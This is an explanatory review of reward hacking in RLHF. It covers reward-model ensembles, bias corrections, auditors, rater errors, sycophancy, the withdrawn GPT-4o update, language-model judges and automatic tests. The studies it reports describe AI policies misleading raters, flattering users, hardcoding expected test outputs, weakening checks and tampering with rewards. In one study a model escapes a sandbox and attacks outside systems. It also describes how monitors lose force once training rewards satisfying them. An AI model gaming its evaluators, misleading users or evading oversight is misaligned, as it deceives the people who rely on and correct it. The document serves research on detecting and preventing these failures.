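| Reward model size | KL weight | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
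|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Even different pretraining did not prevent the drop in scores with the smallest reward models, but it prevented the drop with models of 770 million parameters. With 3 billion parameters, no score fell, and the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

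These scores may be too favorable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones and could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those comparisons, to judge the policies trained with the 3-billion-parameter models. This evaluation showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point.

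The researchers then looked for specific exploits in policies trained on 770-million-parameter reward models and found five that ensembles didn't prevent. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons were formatted as lists. After training on an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining, the policy wrote lists about half the time. In the Reddit task, summaries became twice as long, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong, and every reward model in the ensemble rewarded such summaries.

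Adding more reward models can't fix errors like these. Suppose each model's error has variance s² and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the averaged error is

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five reward models reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can reduce the variance below 50%. Cautious rules have the same limit because they respond only to the part of the error that differs between models.

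### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues wrote that ensembles with a suitable KL penalty eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it. Their results conflict less than their conclusions, since both found that ensembles beat single reward models and that overoptimization could persist in reinforcement learning.

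The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. When people supply the labels, all the reward models can learn the same human bias, such as a preference for longer summaries. When a gold reward model supplies them, the same bias would count as part of the true reward, so the experiment could not detect it. The flipped labels in Coste and colleagues' experiments were random mistakes, which ensembles handle well because such mistakes are unlikely to make all five models favor the same kind of bad answer.

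The studies also measured different things. If the gold model gives lists higher scores, the gold score can keep rising while answers turn into lists. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists because they read the policy's answers and compared them with the answers people had judged.

A third difference is how fully each team trained its policies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to near convergence for each KL weight, while Coste and colleagues recorded scores at points during single runs. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, a policy partway through a run may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its KL divergence, so scoring policies mid-run may be a weaker test of the reward model.

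### Cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a version that needs less computation, in which one network with 1.3 billion parameters has three output layers, each producing its own score. Policies trained on this network reached about the same gold score as policies trained on three separate reward models, and both did better than policies trained on a single reward model. The network's three scores came from the same internal features, so much of the full ensemble's advantage may have come from averaging out noise in the final layer.

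WARM, a weight-averaging method that Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes even less compute. A developer fine-tunes several reward models from the same starting network with different settings, then averages their weights into a single network. If scores depended linearly on the weights, this network's score would be exactly the mean of the separate models' scores. In a neural network, it only approximates that mean.

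Averaging the reward models into one network has two drawbacks. The network gives a single score, which leaves no disagreement to penalize, so an answer that the models would separately score 9, 1 and 0 would get about 3.3. The models must also share their pretraining, which rules out the variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three reward models designed to resist hacking (WARM, InfoRM and RRM), all of which had learned to score biased answers above unbiased ones. Policies trained on each of them by reinforcement learning became more biased, much faster with WARM than with the other two. In best-of-n sampling, drawing more answers increased both the bias and the win rate, at almost the same rate for all three models. The worked example shows the same shared mistake. If all the models score the biased answer higher, averaging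 them only makes that error more consistent.

### Correcting a known bias

Another approach is to remove one exploit at a time. *ODIN* (2024) addresses length by training a reward model with two output layers, one to track an answer's length and the other to track quality separately from length. The policy then trains only on the quality score. *ODIN* found a better trade-off between quality and length with both of the reinforcement learning algorithms it tested. It left other kinds of hacking to future work.

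Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can strengthen another. They used a simpler correction, a length penalty. While training a 3-billion-parameter language model with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer, and they ran each version four times.

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One plausible reason is that dropping hedges and qualifications is an easy way to shorten an answer. This is direct evidence for the relocation view, because the penalty fixed the length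 problem but created a new one.

A developer who checked the corrected reward only on existing answers would have missed this. Developers estimate a correction from those answers, so the bias will appear to be gone when they test on them. The policy then learns to give different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers, even one that uses the true reward, can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far.

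A survey of 30 published works on correcting biases found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had worked. The survey recommends optimizing against the corrected reward from at least two different starting policies, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. *ODIN* meets part of this standard because it trained policies on the corrected reward, but it did not look for exploits that might have replaced padding.

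### Training against discovered exploits

Developers can also search for exploits before the policy finds them. Bukharin and colleagues added successful attacks to a reward model's training data. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and trained a separate detector, which they call the auditor.

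In the first stage, a language model called the hacker learns to write answers that score highly on the frozen reward model and that the auditor still rates as likely to be genuine. The auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. It trains on answers that people preferred, as examples of genuine answers, and on some of the hacker's answers, as examples of exploits. These exploits scored well above the preferred answer but differed from the rejected answer in an unusual direction inside the reward model. The hacker and the auditor take turns training, so each adapts to the other.

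In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward

R × A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets how severely the auditor's doubts reduce it. In one test on answers with similarly high scores, the average value of A was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its score and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The rule needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

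The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model, one of the three language models tested. Sycophancy is how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, and gaming is how often it cheated on programming tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into its program. Helpfulness comes from the sycophancy experiment.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Gaming |
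|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Single reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
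| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The table also reports a recent outside test of ensembles and ODIN. Both reduced all three exploits but lowered helpfulness by about 12 points. ODIN did not shift the policy from padding toward sycophancy or gaming, which is evidence against the simplest version of the relocation view, although the experiment did not measure confidence. The developers of a competing method made the comparison, and they had more reason to tune their own method than the other two.

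The auditor kept nearly all of the helpfulness and reduced hacking the most, but gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the auditor checks answers throughout training. But the auditor is also frozen in the second stage, so a policy could eventually find its errors. They expect the auditor to hold up because it has already faced a hacker trying to evade it. That is reasonable, but it depends on how thoroughly the hacker searched for errors. A stronger test would train a new hacker against the finished auditor for much longer.

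One of their side experiments suggests that such a hacker might succeed. They trained the first-stage hacker directly on the combined reward, R × A^γ. Its yield of confirmed exploits was lower than the usual hacker's (0.44 versus 0.71), but still high for a reward meant to remove the incentive for exploits.

The auditor also worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of exploit. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length recognized each other's exploits fairly well, but were only slightly better than chance at recognizing gaming. Training with the sycophancy auditor reduced gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an auditor trained on gaming reduced it to 19.6%. In these experiments, exploits spread to new tasks more readily than the defense did. A hacker trained only to game programming tests also became sycophantic more often, with the rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%.

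Beigi and colleagues note that their method may miss exploits that come from flaws in the preference data. If people consistently preferred flattering answers, the auditor's genuine examples could include flattery. They reduced this risk by checking the preferred answers against a separate measure for each task, but many tasks have no such measure.

### Detecting hacking after training

A related method looks for reward hacking in a policy after training. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare the policy's answers with those of the model it started from, and train a new network to estimate the reward that would explain the difference. This inverts the formula that gives the best policy for a given reward under a KL penalty. They then split the estimated reward into contributions from many separate features, and flag the features whose contributions are unusually high on known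 examples of hacking.

The estimated rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the real ones, and over 90% of the answers that the flagged features identified as hacked were hacked. When the researchers trained policies further with those features removed or penalized, hacking fell significantly and the models' abilities stayed within 3% of their original level.

The method doesn't need access to the original reward model, which makes it useful for auditing another developer's model. However, someone has to supply examples of the hacking first, so it can show how a known exploit earns its reward but can't directly flag one that nobody has noticed.

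## Whether the exploit passes to the human raters

Most of the methods so far try either to make a reward model predict human judgments more accurately or to keep the policy where the reward model's predictions are good. They help much less if the judgments themselves are wrong.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of overoptimization. The reward model may fail to match the labels, and the labels may fail to match what people want. Their experiments measure only the first mismatch, because they treat the gold model's labels as the true reward.

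For a given answer, let T be its true reward, H the score that would predict raters' choices exactly, and S the reward model's score. The total error is then

S − T = (S − H) + (H − T).

More comparisons, larger reward models and ensembles can all shrink S − H, but none of them changes H − T.

Suppose raters compare correct answers with polished wrong ones and choose the wrong ones 70% of the time. A reward model that predicts these choices perfectly will score the wrong answers ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher. If the starting policy gives a polished wrong answer 5% of the time and a correct one otherwise, the best policy under a KL penalty with λ = 0.2 gives a wrong one 78% of the time, even though the reward model predicts the raters correctly.

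### Answers that look right

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters couldn't judge depth from the video. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this failure to the human feedback and distinguish it from failures in which a reward model generalizes badly. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

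*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback, or on a close imitation of it, makes language models better at fooling people. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience and paid them more for correct judgments.

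For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. They chose this reward to imitate their raters, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

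| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

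Raters approved more outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the reading task, raters approved more than half of these wrong answers after training, which is worse than chance.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on tests, and wrong programs often passed the tests raters had just written. One program passed all four of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

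The programming reward was not a learned model, but it shows the effect of rating errors especially clearly. Its correlation with a rater's verdict was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters. By this measure, the reward's two tests predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater could, so the gap between proxy and ratings was small. The ratings correlated less with whether the program was actually correct, at 0.49.

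Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and the rate at which raters approved wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that models learned to mislead people because the reward was flawed, not simply because they were trained with reinforcement learning.

The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters and covered only two tasks, and the raters gave yes-or-no judgments under a time limit. Raters with more time or skill might have caught more errors. But better conditions for the people who supply the training labels may not be enough, because the task-specific reward model learned from judgments made without a time limit.

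### Sycophancy in preference data

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong, is another way to win approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

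Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human judgments, on answers to 266 common misconceptions. The model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

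Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They hadn't written the prompts, so the agreeing answers didn't flatter them personally. Some of those who chose the false answer probably found it convincing.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often the right response. They graded the answers in three preference datasets for agreeableness and the users' claims for validity. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

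| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, raters favored agreeing with a claim more when the claim was valid. In Chatbot Arena, they favored agreement most strongly when the claim was moral and invalid. Raters in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from people in five countries collected to study differences in values, showed almost no overall preference for agreement.

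Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even sound labels could cause sycophancy. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will have good reason to prefer responses that agree with them, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Some sycophancy may therefore be an ordinary generalization error by the reward model.

### How optimization amplifies a preference for agreement

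A slight preference in the ratings can have a large effect on the policy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that light optimization against an idealized reward model with unlimited data makes a policy more sycophantic if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher, on average, than answers that correct the user. When the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, the reward model scores answers this way if the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction is positive.

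Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is absurd. Their average log-odds of choosing agreement is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light optimization reduces sycophancy. Under heavy optimization, the highest scores matter more than the average, and a few very persuasive agreeing answers can make sycophancy rise again.

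To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' published test set, in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling became more sycophantic as n increased, and on the others it became less so.

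Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from the preferences rather than from a failure of reward modeling. Their theory shows that biased preferences are enough to cause it. Their experiment can't show that biased preferences were the cause in practice, because they measured the scores of real reward models, which may also have generalized badly from sound labels.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

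On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that the changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

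The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether users liked the answers. If flattery could raise the reward, it could raise the trial results too. The testers' doubts were more useful because the testers were judging the model's behavior against OpenAI's guidelines, not just reporting whether they enjoyed the conversation.

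The users may not have made a mistake. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may have liked it but might not want an assistant that always flatters them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users eventually tire of flattery, but not if they never notice that the advice was bad.

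### A new exploit or an old fault

Someone could reasonably object that none of this is relocation, because people misjudged evidence and enjoyed flattery long before anyone trained a reward model. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training on human-written text probably contributed. Sycophancy can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user just before the question, 14 models wrongly agreed with users about 7 percentage points more often on average.

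These findings show that the raters' weaknesses, and some of the behavior that appeals to them, already existed, but not that the weaknesses would have affected training under a different reward. The CoastRunners boat could not earn points by appearing to race well, because the game counted only the targets it hit. When human judgments supply the reward, appearing to do well is enough to earn it. Wen and colleagues' comparison supports this, because training with a reward for correctness misled raters far less than training with a reward that imitated human judgment.

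Human raters made errors before reward models existed, but learning the reward from their judgments can train the policy to exploit those errors. For a developer, this relocates reward hacking, because they have swapped a score with known loopholes for one that depends on what people fail to notice. The "reward pits" that raters created in the Atari experiments by trying to encourage progress were a milder version of this problem.

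The new exploits may also be harder to detect. When a policy exploits errors that only the reward model makes, the result is often obviously bad, like the repetitive text in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, and people can reject it. As reward models get better at predicting people's judgments, fewer of these exploits should work, and more of the remaining exploits should fool people too. Wen and colleagues' results don't settle whether this happens, because approval of wrong answers in the reading task rose by about 24 points with both the task-specific and the general reward model.

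### Helping the raters

Defenders of learned rewards can reply that AI can help the raters. In critique, a language model points out possible flaws in an answer and the rater checks them. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, which gives each an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, and a person decides which is right. In recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers train AI assistants to help with evaluation, use them to help people judge harder tasks, and repeat the process. Gao and colleagues see this as a way to reduce the mismatch between labels and what people want, though they note its theoretical limitations.

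These methods assume that it is easier to confirm a flaw than to find one. This is often true of programs, because a rater who can't follow a tangled program can still run an input that makes it fail.

Imperfect assistance is still useful if it makes raters right more often than wrong, because training then reduces the share of polished wrong answers. In the earlier example, raters chose these answers 70% of the time, and training raised their share from 5% to 78%. If assistance cut the 70% to 30%, the same training would lower their share from 5% to less than 0.1%.

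An AI assistant has to help raters catch every kind of misleading answer the policy can find. If it helps with fabricated quotations but not with subtle errors of logic, training will still reward those errors. The assistant may also mislead raters, especially if its own training rewarded it for sounding convincing.

By Wen and colleagues' figures, an assistant helping the raters would have to prevent between a third and two fifths of their mistaken approvals after training just to restore the original rate. This assumes that the policy doesn't adapt to the assistant, which it probably would if the assisted ratings became its new reward.

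The white lines in OpenAI's robot experiment show that a simple aid can remove a particular exploit. There is less evidence that aids help raters judge complex answers. Wen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most research on assisting raters had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors, and named a 2022 study of AI-written critiques as an exception.

Tests on deliberately planted errors may be too easy. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had trained to write them when a trigger was present. But the detector did little better than chance on programs from a model that had learned through ordinary training to mislead raters.

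A 2026 result gives some support for breaking a judgment into smaller steps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that assesses whether the user's claim is valid separately from whether the answer challenges it. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples, and with an expert panel on 93% of another 99. But the grader is a language model, not a person with an assistant, and in the main experiments it received an assessment of each claim's validity in advance. The researchers also did not train a policy to score well on it, so its accuracy under optimization is unknown.

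Developers can also choose different raters or give them a different task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters and a better balance of valid and invalid claims. They suggest that the way Community Alignment framed the task may explain why its raters favored agreement less. But the datasets also contain different conversations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the framing. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because people tend to prefer answers that share their misconceptions.

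If the ratings can't be fixed, a developer could correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with false claims that would keep a policy from becoming more sycophantic than it was at the start. Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer only hints at it or supports the user by omission. They warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

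## Whether language-model judges and automatic tests escape the problem

Developers can also score answers without people. A language-model judge reads each answer and grades it, often against a rubric. An automatic test is a program that checks the result, for example by running code that the policy wrote. Developers use these methods alongside a classic reward model or in place of one.

### What a judge changes

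A classic reward model gives an answer a single score without reasons. A judge with a rubric gives a verdict on each criterion, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction, and the reward is usually the share of criteria met. People can read the verdicts to find mistakes. They can also change the standard by editing a sentence of the rubric, whereas changing a classic reward model requires new comparisons and more training. Because the rubric states what counts as a good answer, judging depends less on a standard inferred from human choices in which length or flattery happened to accompany quality.

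The judge makes its own errors. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on AI judgments optimizes one model's approximation of human values and can learn to exploit that model's biases. Because the judge reads the policy's answer, the policy can also learn to write passages that influence the grading. If the judge and the policy come from the same pretrained model, they may make the same mistakes, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did.

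A fairly accurate judge can still reward bluffing. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and the judge always credits a criterion that an answer meets. It also wrongly credits an unmet criterion 60% of the time if the answer claims to meet it, and 10% of the time otherwise. An answer that meets six criteria and makes no false claims scores 6.4 on average, while one that meets only three but claims to meet all ten scores 7.2. These rates are invented, but any judge that is more likely to credit an unmet criterion when the answer claims to meet it creates some incentive to bluff.

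### Policies trained on a judge's score

In both 2026 experiments that trained policies on medical rubrics, scores rose without a matching rise in quality, possibly for different reasons. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a stronger panel rejected a growing share of the new credits given by the weak checker, which suggests that the weak checker was making mistakes a stronger judge should make less often.

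The falling benchmark score in *Rubric Dropout* may also have come from something the rubric left out. Even a perfect judge would then have given full marks to a policy that neglected it. Fixing this requires someone to notice the omission and add a criterion. Baldo and colleagues in effect wrote a rubric this way when they added penalties during training, and the penalties delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

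Raychev and colleagues' results with generative reward models suggest that a larger judge helps, but that a developer can't safely choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Their largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether a much larger one would remain reliable in longer training.

Language-model judges are good at recognizing cheating by policies that were not trained against them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) put coding agents in an environment where cheating was easy and compared three detectors with human review: a language-model judge, tests that the agents couldn't see, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

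That result doesn't apply to a judge whose verdict is the reward. Baker and colleagues' monitor was also a good detector until training rewarded the agents for satisfying it. A judge may therefore be more useful as a separate check than as part of the reward. A developer who puts it in the reward needs a different check to find out whether training has worked.

### What an automatic test changes

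A program that compares a number with the right answer or runs a piece of code doesn't reward padding or flattery. It doesn't extrapolate to unfamiliar answers as a neural network does, and it applies the same standard to every answer. But it covers only what its author thought to check. Wang and colleagues note that tests of this kind reward only the final result, not how the policy reached it, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

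A policy can cheat on a test by passing the cases it covers without solving the problem, or by interfering with the test. Interfering is a form of reward tampering. It has become easier since Leike and colleagues wrote about it in 2018, because agents that write and run programs now often work on the same computer as the test that scores them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, reports that agents cheat in both ways. Some reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and some cheat after being told not to.

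An important advantage of pass/fail tests over a learned score is that an exploit can earn as much as an honest solution but not more. Under a KL penalty, if two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the best policy as in the starting one. The next table uses invented starting probabilities and λ = 0.2. The test gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for a fail. The learned score gives 1 to an honest solution, 0 to a failure and, by mistake, 2 to the exploit.

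| Problem and reward | Before training: honest, exploit, failure | After training: honest, exploit, failure |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, test | 20%, 1%, 79% | 93%, 5%, 2% |
| Hard problem, test | 0.1%, 1%, 98.9% | 6%, 57%, 38% |
| Easy problem, learned score | 20%, 1%, 79% | 12%, 88%, 0.3% |

On the easy problem, the test mostly reinforces honest solutions because the policy finds them more often than the exploit. On the hard problem, honest solutions are so rare that the policy learns the exploit instead. With the learned score, the policy learns the exploit even on the easy problem, because the score ranks the exploit first.

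The table treats each problem separately, but a neural-network policy that learns to cheat on hard problems may start cheating on easy ones too. The advantage in the first row would then disappear.

### When cheating takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how this happens across 325 training runs. They trained language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, using 33 different combinations of starting model, problem order, number of answers drawn per problem, learning rate and similar settings. Both environments had known loopholes. In one, the policy could weaken the check on its own work, and in the other, it could satisfy a few visible examples without solving the problem.

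A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the full set of tests or the check that contained the loophole. So an exploit could earn as much as a correct solution, as in the table. The researchers labeled every answer as correct, hacking or other, and defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the answers were hacks.

How often a model hacked before training was not enough to predict the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start reached it much later, and runs with identical recipes reached it at different times. Among programs that passed only the visible examples, genuine but wrong attempts were fairly common at first and programs that copied the expected outputs were much rarer, but the copying programs came to dominate. One plausible reason is that a wrong method helps on only one problem, while copying the expected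 outputs works on nearly all of them.

To predict the onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that ignores the network's weights. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws a batch of simulated answers and then updates the probabilities by a rule that, in simplified form, is

new probability ∝ α × old probability + β.

The factor α strengthens or weakens a tendency the model already has on that problem. The term β adds tendencies from rewards on other problems, which is how cheating can spread. The simulator learns both from a few real training runs and can then simulate training recipes that nobody has tried.

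The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight recipes for the larger one. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, probably because the onset varies so much between runs that five are too few.

They then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems and tested these in real training. On average, hacking took 96.6% more training steps to reach half of all answers than under four standard orderings. Before that point, the new orderings also produced correct programs slightly more often. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when the policy has already found a hack and few honest solutions compete with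 it. Drawing more answers per problem could also make hacking start earlier, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit.

This method contains reward hacking for a limited number of training steps but does not remove it. Developers must already know the loophole, because the simulator learns from runs in which someone has labeled the hacks. Deng and colleagues add that closing every loophole in advance gets harder as tasks become more realistic, and cite a 2026 Anthropic report that loopholes had begun to appear faster than people could filter or fix them.

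### What cheating on tests can teach a model

It may be far too late to stop training when half of all answers are reward hacks. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on a model that they had taught about reward hacks and then trained on coding environments from the company's production training. They tested the model for misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive conduct, with six evaluations. Its results on all six got worse at about the time successful hacks passed 2% of attempts.

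Rewarded cheating best explains the rise in misalignment in the study. When the researchers trained on the same environments with a penalty for hacking, misalignment didn't rise, so ordinary coding practice was not the cause. The model had learned about the hacks from specially written documents, but those documents didn't make it more misaligned before reinforcement learning began. Misalignment also rose when the model got the information about the hacks from its prompt instead.

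In August 2026, Anthropic researchers followed this with a much larger experiment. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's largest, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They wanted to approximate what real training might produce if the company had made little effort to prevent hacking.

After learning to cheat in training, the model broke out of its restricted environment in simulated security exercises and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave dangerous biological advice when a grader rewarded it. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack. Deng and colleagues note that the result suggests hacking during training could lead to harmful actions after release.

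Comparing the model with its earlier version shows that the training changed it, but can't separate the effect of the loopholes from the effect of so much reinforcement learning. The penalty run in the 2025 study is better evidence on that point, although it used a different model. The attacks also took place in simulations based partly on real incidents, and the researchers concluded only that reward hacking in training was a plausible risk factor in those incidents.

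The relocation view's argument about agents that plan assumes that an agent aims at the score, and the August model came close to doing so. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task at hand. An agent would probably need a longer-term aim like these to resist later corrections to its reward, so the experiment supports only part of the argument.

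### How often current agents cheat

Researchers usually measure cheating by having people or language models read through what an agent did. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this by planting loopholes in 21 text-based games and having a program record whenever an agent used one. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in runs of three games each. The models cheated in 17.2% of runs on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%.

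In a separate experiment with five models, most cheated more as the games got harder, which fits the idea that exploits compete with honest solutions. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. In long series of games, a model that had cheated once was almost certain to cheat again. Some of the recorded cheating may have been innocent, because opening a file that contained the solution counted as cheating even if the model didn't use it.

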